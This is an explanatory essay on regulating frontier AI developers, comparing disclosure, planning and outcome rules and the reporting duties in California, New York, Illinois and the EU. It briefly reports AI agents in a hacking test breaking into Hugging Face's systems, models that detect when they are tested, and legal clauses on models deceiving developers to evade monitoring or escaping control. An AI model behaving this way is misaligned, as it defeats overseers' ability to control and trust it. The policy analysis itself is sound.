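# Prescribed reports or required results: how to regulate frontier AI developers

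## Rules that ask for a report, a process or a result

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union and several American states now have laws aimed specifically at these companies. Much of what the laws require is paperwork: a published safety plan, an account of each new model's risks, and a notice to the authorities when something goes wrong. Supporters think governments need to see what the companies are doing before they can sensibly control it. Some critics think the paperwork protects nobody, and would rather have the law state a safety result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

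Legislators mostly decide which developers to regulate by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets it at 10²⁶ and adds a revenue test of $500 million for large developers. In practice, the large developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). Computation is fairly easy to measure, and Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, noted that a high threshold automatically exempts small firms, because the biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But computation is a rough guide. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls it a proxy for what a model can do, which is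 itself only a proxy for risk.

The harms at issue are mass deaths or damage on a very large scale, and four routes to them come up repeatedly. First, a model might guide someone through making a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. That is worrying, though making a weapon takes more than knowing the science. Second, a model might do the skilled work in a cyberattack. Third, a developer might lose control of its model. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when AI agents working through a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company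 that hosts AI models. Fourth, AI research might be automated, and models that do the work of building their successors could make the other three dangers grow faster than anybody can test for them.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging any of this, because the developer holds the model, the test results and the usage records. Waiting for release does not solve the problem, since a model can do damage while only the company is using it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also disclosed that the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The public learned these things from OpenAI's own posts, and a company with worse news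 would have a reason to publish less.

### What a rule targets

Arguments about these laws tend to confuse what a rule targets with how specific it is. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the most useful classification of targets. It divides any company's work into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which government steps in.

- A technology-based rule intervenes in the acting. It names the equipment a company must install or the steps it must follow.
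- A performance-based rule, which many people call outcome-based, intervenes at the output. It states a result that the company must achieve or avoid and leaves the means to the company.
- A management-based rule intervenes in the planning. The company must work out its own risks, write a plan for them and (usually) follow it, while the government leaves the content of the plan open.

Meat inspection is their clearest example. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which are poor ways to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to map every stage of production, identify the points where they could stop contamination, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and find the cause whenever a reading exceeded the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a plant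 that ships spoiled meat has broken the rules even if its plan is good. A frontier developer's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks, is similar to a meat processor's plan.

Management-based rules can also be very weak. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less of them, but did not require anyone to carry out the plans, and the public could not read them.

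Prescribed reporting is a legal duty to disclose listed items in a set form or at set times, whatever the company would have chosen to say. Disclosure has no stage of its own in this scheme, and Coglianese and Lazer classify such duties by their purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, the information is itself the goal. If the purpose is to make managers notice a risk and act on it, Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation. Supporters of the frontier AI laws generally hope for both, which makes the laws hard to judge, because how widely a report is read doesn't show whether writing it changed anything inside the company.

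Coglianese and Lazer also say when each type should work. If government can measure the output cheaply, it can use performance rules. If the companies are similar and their technology is stable, it can require a specific technology. If neither condition holds, it is left with management-based rules, and the theory is that companies know their own operations better than any official does. Frontier AI technology is plainly not stable. It is much harder to say whether anyone can measure how dangerous a model is, at a tolerable cost and before it hurts somebody, and much of the case for outcome-based rules depends on the answer. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that management-based rules have a weakness too, because companies that do not share the public's goals will probably not carry out expensive plans in ways that serve those goals.

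### How specific a rule is

Schuett and colleagues use two requirements with the same aim to show the range from rules to principles. One is a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which the legislature sets in advance and a camera can check. The other is a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which leaves drivers to decide what is reasonable and the authorities to judge their decisions afterwards. The duty is an example of a principles-based rule, a broad standard of conduct whose meaning officials and courts settle case by case.

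Precise rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and reward box-ticking or even cheating. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly in official tests but not on the road. Broad principles last longer and can cover situations nobody foresaw, but a company cannot be sure it has complied, and the regulator needs enough expertise to judge whether it has.

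Any target can go with either kind of wording, as these invented duties show (the wording about safe and secure systems and the testing protocol follow examples in Schuett and colleagues):

| Target | Stated broadly | Stated in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Be open about serious risks | Report a safety incident to the state within 15 days |
| Planning | Manage severe risks responsibly | Analyse a listed set of hazards and revise the analysis every year |
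| Safety measures | Take reasonable care | Before release, test for dangerous abilities with a named protocol |
| Result | Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure | The model must refuse 90% of a fixed set of attack requests |

People use the names for these kinds of rules inconsistently. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and its successor *Regulatory Markets* (2023) treat "performance-based", "outcomes-based" and "principles-based" as names for one approach, which specifies results either as metrics or as principles. Schuett and colleagues report that people have used "outcome-based" and even "management-based" for principles-based regulation, though they add that some scholars see real differences between the terms. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) objects that people sometimes mislabel management rules as "performance-based".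 The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling, groups "outcome-based regulation" with liability after an accident. So somebody who calls for outcome-based regulation of AI could mean laws as different as a numerical standard that a laboratory can test, a general duty to be careful, or liability after an accident.

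### Two meanings of "prescriptive"

The term "prescriptive" is even more confusing, because people use it both as a description and as an insult. A law can prescribe what a company must report, in what form and by what date, or it can prescribe which safety measures the company must take. A legislature can do either without doing the other.

SB 53 is strict about reporting but requires little in the way of safety measures. A developer has fifteen days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and twenty-four hours if the danger is imminent. Yet Stanford Law School points out that the law mandates no testing protocol, does not define an adequate risk assessment, and does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. Anthropic (2025) could therefore accurately endorse the bill as "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates"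 of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Anthropic was referring to safety measures, and a critic who calls SB 53 prescriptive because of its deadlines and lists would also be right.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment to the bill that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in an emergency. A developer could have met this requirement by disclosing that it could not, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to keep the ability to shut the model down.

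Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was too early to write required tests into law, because experts had not agreed on which tests to use. They suggested that developers first report the assessments they were already running, and that regulators turn these into requirements over time. On that view, a law that requires no particular safety measures is an early stage of regulation.

Defenders of planning rules contrast them with prescription because the company picks its own controls. The National Academies disagree, because such rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves" and allow no substitute for the planning. The committee avoided the word "prescriptive" where it could, having found that people use it and "performance-based" in an ["inconsistent and misleading manner"](#).

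### One risk under five kinds of rule

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help an attacker get into a power company's network and from there to the equipment that controls the supply. Recent reports make this danger plausible. In August 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that American agencies had warned of hackers preparing to use AI-written scripts to attack a common type of Siemens industrial controller, which energy and water companies use to run pumps and monitor processes. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covered research that pointed to the same danger. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network, without human help, in every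 run they completed. Their predecessor had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but is little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

Under a **reporting duty**, the developer must publish its risk assessment before release and notify the state if an incident occurs. A regulator can check that the documents arrived on time and covered the listed items. If it has access to the company's records, it can also check whether the documents are true. It cannot object to the model itself. A developer would comply even if it accurately reported that its model was good at attacking power companies and that it planned to release it.

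A **planning duty** requires the developer to work out how its model could contribute to such an attack, choose controls, decide what test result would trigger stronger ones, and keep to the plan. OpenAI's framework works this way. It defines the Critical level as, among other things, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems with no human involved, and it requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level both during development and before release. The regulator can ask whether the plan covers power companies and whether the company did what the plan required when the test result came in. But if the company set its trigger absurdly high, a rule that only requires a plan gives the regulator no grounds to object. SB 53 already imposes part of this duty, since by Anthropic's account developers face penalties for breaking the commitments in their published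 frameworks.

A **duty of reasonable care** requires the developer to take the precautions that a careful company in its position would take, without listing them. A regulator would judge the developer's conduct against what other developers do and what it knew or should have known. After the August warning, for example, a developer would struggle to claim that it had not considered attacks on industrial controllers. The regulator could also challenge the absurdly high trigger. But the regulator needs staff who can win an argument with the developer's engineers, and the developer may not find out what the duty required until it has breached it.

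The law might set a **numerical limit**, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 90% of a fixed set of requests for help with cyberattacks, with the regulator running the test. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so on those figures Astra would pass and its predecessor would fail. It is less clear how much a pass would protect the public. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent, OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, and getting one answer is not the same as causing a blackout. But the test measures only how the model responds to a list of requests, while the public cares whether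 the power company is safe from attack. Fixed tests also become less reliable over time. OpenAI built a fresh version of one hacking benchmark after Astra scored 100% on the original, out of concern that the model might have seen the answers in training. Whoever drafts the limit must also choose whether to test with the safeguards on or off, which could decide the result for a model like Astra.

**Liability after the fact.** Liability doesn't require the developer to produce a document or reach a test score. If an attack aided by its model causes a blackout and a court finds the developer responsible, it pays damages. The prospect of paying is meant to make the developer take precautions, just as it leads building staff to put out signs on wet floors, an example from the National Academies. A regulator has nothing to inspect before the attack. Afterwards, a court has to decide whether the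 attacker would have succeeded without the model's help, and the damages may be more than the developer can pay, a possibility that Schuett and colleagues raise about the costs of frontier AI generally. The court would also want to know what the developer's tests found before release, and the best evidence may well be a report that another rule required.

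## What frontier developers must report now, to whom and when

Four laws require reports of this kind: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and the EU's AI Act. Only the California and EU duties apply now. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois delays its two most demanding duties until 2028.

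The New York and Illinois laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, the subject of most of the reports. *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

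The wording on cyberattacks is narrower than it looks. The attack on the power company would count if the model carried it out largely on its own. If a hacker directed the model step by step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however large the blackout, because a human was overseeing the model.

### California, duty by duty

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to write a safety framework covering ten topics, publish it on its website and follow it. The developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover technical standards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained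 model), incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and how it will update the framework.

The developer picks the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but a company that never used them could arguably comply by saying so. The developer must review the framework at least once a year but need only update it "as appropriate", so a review need not produce a new document. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither the original nor the revised framework needs the state government's approval.

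The second document is the transparency report, due before or when a model is released. Every frontier developer must publish one, including those below the revenue threshold, but smaller developers need only give a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card, which most developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report, and the law sets no minimum length.

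It also leaves the developer a good deal of control over when a report is due. A "substantially modified" version of an existing model needs a new report, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework. Companies that revise their released models every few weeks have many chances to use that discretion.

SB 53 requires only one periodic report. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can instead specify "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. AGORA's text gives the office no power to refuse, though the Attorney General could presumably argue in court that a schedule was unreasonable.

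The word "any" also means that the developer must summarise only the assessments it has made, and no clause sets how often it must make one. A company that committed to monthly assessments in its framework would break the law by skipping them, but one that committed to a single assessment a year might have nothing to send for the other three quarters.

Cal OES's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for confidentially filing incident reports, which members of the public can also submit, and the periodic summaries. The page repeats the statute's one sentence on the summaries and doesn't list what they must contain. Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Anonymised, aggregated information about incidents will instead appear in a yearly report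 to the Legislature and the Governor, starting on 1 January 2027.

Incident reports have the firmest deadlines and the tightest definition. A developer must report:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

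Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet hurt anyone or destroyed anything. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would owe California no incident report until someone was killed or injured. If the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, it would count as a reportable incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

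A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. The office's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

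Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody checks redactions in advance. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

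The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation for failing to file, making a false statement, missing an incident deadline or breaking its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still produce the basic release report and the incident reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

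The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone much further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required safety protocols before training began, yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's law started out tougher than California's. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).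 The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article, including the prohibition, and replaced it with a near copy of California's law. New York had enacted something like an outcome-based rule, in very broad terms, and replaced it with reporting requirements within about three months.

The amended law still differs from California's in ways that affect compliance. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if they are still investigating. Their framework must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

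Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers company names, addresses, major owners and contact people, not safety information. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can charge it $1,000 a day. For failures in the safety documents, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that.

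The New York office can also write rules, so the state's list of duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as providing follow-up information after an incident or sending safety frameworks directly. California's emergency office has no comparable power, so adding duties there would require a legislative vote.

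Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The act borrows most of California's text, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Developers must renew the disclosure statement every year instead of every two years, and must provide the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format.

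The main novelty is an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the framework and reporting duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state.

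*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two states, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no other American AI law has one like it. However, the auditor checks the developer only against the statute and the developer's own framework, so a company that sets weak thresholds and follows them should pass.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections as starting in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028. The statute gives no separate start date for release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports, so they appear to begin with the law on 1 January 2027. For a year, then, Illinois will require summaries of risk assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This hardly matters in practice, since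 any affected company will already have a framework for California.

### The European Union

European law covers more companies and more kinds of harm. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes the Act's computing threshold, a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all nine have at their core a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. But the EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm, most of which would not qualify as catastrophic in California.

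The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

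Signatories send their safety framework to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, within five business days of finalising it, and reassess it at least every 12 months. They must also send the office a model report by the time a model goes on the market. This report requires far more than California's transparency report. It must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and include the test results, with sample inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable successor is about to be released.

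The deadline for a developer's first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights, even if no one is hurt), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

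The American states and Europe differ most in who can read these documents. In the American states, the public gets the framework and the release report, with redactions, and officials get short confidential summaries. In Europe, officials get nearly everything unredacted, and the public gets summaries only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

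| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500m | Same | Same | Above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| Public documents | Framework, release report | Same | Same, plus audit report | Summaries where necessary |
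| Sent to officials | Internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, plus disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus audit report | Notification, framework, model reports, incidents |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General | AI Office |
| Regular schedule | Framework review yearly; summaries every 3 months or as the developer specifies | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule; statement every 2 years | Same as New York, but statement yearly; audit yearly | Framework assessment yearly; model report updates every 6 months |
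| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
| Redactions | Allowed with reasons; keep originals 5 years | Same | Same; auditor sees originals | Very few in what officials receive |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m |

### One developer's reporting year

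This example follows a hypothetical large developer through 2028, when all four regimes should be fully in force. The company sells its models in America and Europe and has signed the EU Code. In March it releases one new frontier model and retires the old one. In June an AI agent escapes the company's control and seriously injures someone, and the company resolves the problem within four weeks. In the autumn it revises its safety framework after the yearly review, and its first Illinois audit report arrives. It keeps to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Its ownership and contact details do not change, so its New York statement, first filed in January 2027, needs no renewal until 2029.

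| Document | Times written | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System card | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Internal-use summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| First incident report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final incident report | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Disclosure statement | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Audit report | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
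| EU model report | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Six-month update | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **7** | **9** | **6** |

The company has 29 duties to publish or file something, but it can meet them with 13 documents if the authorities accept the same text. Twelve of the 29 duties are for internal-use summaries, which the company can meet with four documents, each sent to three states. Eight of the 13 documents are due on some kind of schedule, and the other five are required because the company released a model or had an accident. A second release would require at least three more documents: a system card, an EU notice and a model report.

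California, New York and Illinois copied parts of their laws from each other. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard, since developers offer their models nationwide. Where the laws differ, developers tend to follow the strictest one in practice. A company that must report an accident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

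The total also depends on two choices that the law leaves open. If the company told California, and persuaded New York and Illinois, that one internal-use summary a year was reasonable, the 29 duties would fall to 20 and the 13 documents to 10. If it decided that a major update to its March model was not a "substantial" modification, it would also avoid another American release report. The number of filings is a poor guide to the work involved, because the Illinois disclosure statement lists addresses and shareholders, while the European model report draws on the company's whole testing programme.

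### Federal law and the White House commitment

The federal government could still override the state laws, and CSIS describes several attempts to do so. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed the recommended law.

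By the autumn the administration's position had become less clear. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Overriding state laws by statute would require the kind of legislation he opposed. There is a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper describes as a bipartisan proposal for the federal government to license private bodies to audit large frontier developers.

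The state laws already allow for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California's emergency office can also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that developers may follow instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York has the same arrangement but requires copies of the reports. The Illinois General Assembly will accept a federal substitute only if that substitute also requires independent audits.

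Developers currently provide most of the information that the federal government receives under voluntary agreements. According to CSIS, an executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House had briefly considered making pre-release reviews mandatory after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

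The latest voluntary measure is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting at the White House on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the name Trump used when he published it. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the commitment's four parts as layers of controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

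Under the agreement, as Duball describes it, companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, and bring in outside assessors. An independent committee of the board would review progress reports on the controls. The reports would therefore go mainly to the company's own directors, whereas the state laws and the AI Act name a public authority as the recipient. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

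In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment's promise of independent audits goes further than anything California or New York requires, but a company that broke the promise would face no fine unless it had also written the audits into its safety framework, which California can enforce.

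## The case for prescribed reports

The main supporters of the reporting laws argue that governments know too little about frontier AI to regulate it well, that developers know much more, and that compulsory reports are a low-burden way to close some of the gap. They do not claim that a report makes a model safer on its own.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for prescribed reports. Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report takes no position on any bill, but one of its principles appears word for word in the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Scott Singer was also a lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law that the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026. Given these links,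 it is not surprising that the three documents agree, and John Bailey's support counts for more because he is an outsider. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

Put together, their reasoning has five steps:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about the risks.
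2. Voluntary disclosure is uneven, and companies can withdraw it.
3. If the law lists what everyone must report, outsiders can compare companies.
4. If reports are compulsory, the state can punish false ones.
5. Governments cannot write good outcome-based rules until reports have shown them what to measure.

### The evidence dilemma

All five steps respond to a problem that an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts before it has good evidence, its measures may prove useless, and *Trust but Verify* adds that they may become entrenched. If the government waits, the harm may come first, or models may improve so suddenly that nobody has time to prepare.

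Reporting is worth having whether the risks turn out to be large or small. Officials would hear about large risks sooner and have records to work from. If the risks turn out to be small, companies will have written some documents, many of which they were producing anyway, and the government will have banned nothing. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating" for this reason.

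This makes early action less burdensome, but it doesn't protect anyone who is hurt while the evidence accumulates. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn against waiting for observed harm, and note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also cite the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that ignoring climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. That case for acting on projections could equally support stronger AI rules than SB 53.

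According to *Trust but Verify*, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed in 2025 are now documented: models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Anyone who supported a reporting law only because the evidence was thin now has less reason to stop there. The Carnegie writers seem to agree, since they call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say more should follow.

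### What developers know

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes critical information about frontier AI as "siloed in private companies". Bommasani and colleagues use two older industries to show why that is dangerous. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies publicly stressed that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

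The comparison is imperfect because the tobacco and oil companies' main offence was to cast doubt on science that outsiders already had. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and academic climate projections matched Exxon's. Outsiders have a harder time studying frontier AI because they cannot test a model that the developer has not released. Even after release, a company's terms of service may forbid safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. So the case for compulsory disclosure is probably stronger for AI than for tobacco.

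A better objection is that the developers don't know much either. Bommasani and colleagues concede that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology or its risks. Tests are immature, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so a developer could mislead the government by honestly reporting a good result. Bommasani and colleagues would add outside evaluators, who are more numerous than any company's safety team and have no commercial ties to the company. But outside evaluators need to know what the company has already tested, which they can learn from a report.

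Compulsory reporting could even reduce the available evidence. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a company which must disclose its test results may choose to test less rigorously. SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness because they cover only the assessments a company chooses to make. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. That would make it safer for companies to be candid, but it could also deprive an injured person of the best evidence in a lawsuit.

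### Why not leave it to the companies?

Before these laws, most companies disclosed little. Bommasani and colleagues rely on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers were doing to reduce them, and 15% for how people were using the models. SB 53 covers risks and efforts to reduce them, but hardly covers use, where the scores were lowest.

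There is also evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic announced that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Bommasani and colleagues used these disclosures, which no American frontier AI law required, to update their account of the risks between March and June 2025.

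When reporting was voluntary, companies could stop at any time, and those that published bad news were not necessarily the ones with the most to hide. The California Legislature found that publishing a safety framework was already an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or sufficiently. A legal duty also covers developers that would not report voluntarily. They can still weaken their frameworks, but they have to disclose the change.

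Anthropic was one of the companies that wanted such a duty. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, is an early industry version of the laws that followed. A covered company would have to:

- write and follow a "secure development framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish it
- name a corporate officer responsible for it, and describe how employees could raise concerns
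- publish a system card when it released a model or added a substantial new capability
- certify publicly that it was complying

The company could redact trade secrets and dangerous details if it briefly explained why. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem.

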